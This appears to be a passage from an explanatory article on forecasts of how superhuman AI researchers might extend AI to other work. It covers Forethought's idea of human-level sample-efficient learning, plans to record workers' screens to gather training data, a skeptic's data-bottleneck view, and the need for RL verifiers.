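In the last phase, AI has to learn work that labs have built few environments for. Forethought expects superhuman AI researchers to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does, rather than labs building environments job by job. Such a method could transfer even though trained models transfer poorly, because the same learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, while a network trained on chess can't play Go. A lab could develop the method on math and code, then test it on video games, accounting software and government computer systems before trying it on real jobs.

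Collecting the examples might then take only months. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, the recordings would cover more than 300 years of work in each job. Many companies would refuse to share such data with an AI developer that also serves their competitors. Forethought thinks high prices or exclusive arrangements would persuade enough of them, and guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

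Tadepalli thinks the main disagreement about superintelligence is over how AI would go from being good at AI research to being good at other work. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone, and its makers call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Skeptics think the step depends on how fast labs can collect data in other fields, which METR's findings about Anthropic do not address. Tadepalli finds a data bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely.

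Forethought's answer to the skeptics depends on the new learning method. Forethought isn't sure that training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, but it expects some combination of learning within a session, synthetic data and new kinds of AI to be enough. If the method falls short, labs would still have the recordings, but these only show people doing a job and don't include scores for a model's own attempts. Training a model with RL to outperform those people would require a verifier for each kind of work.
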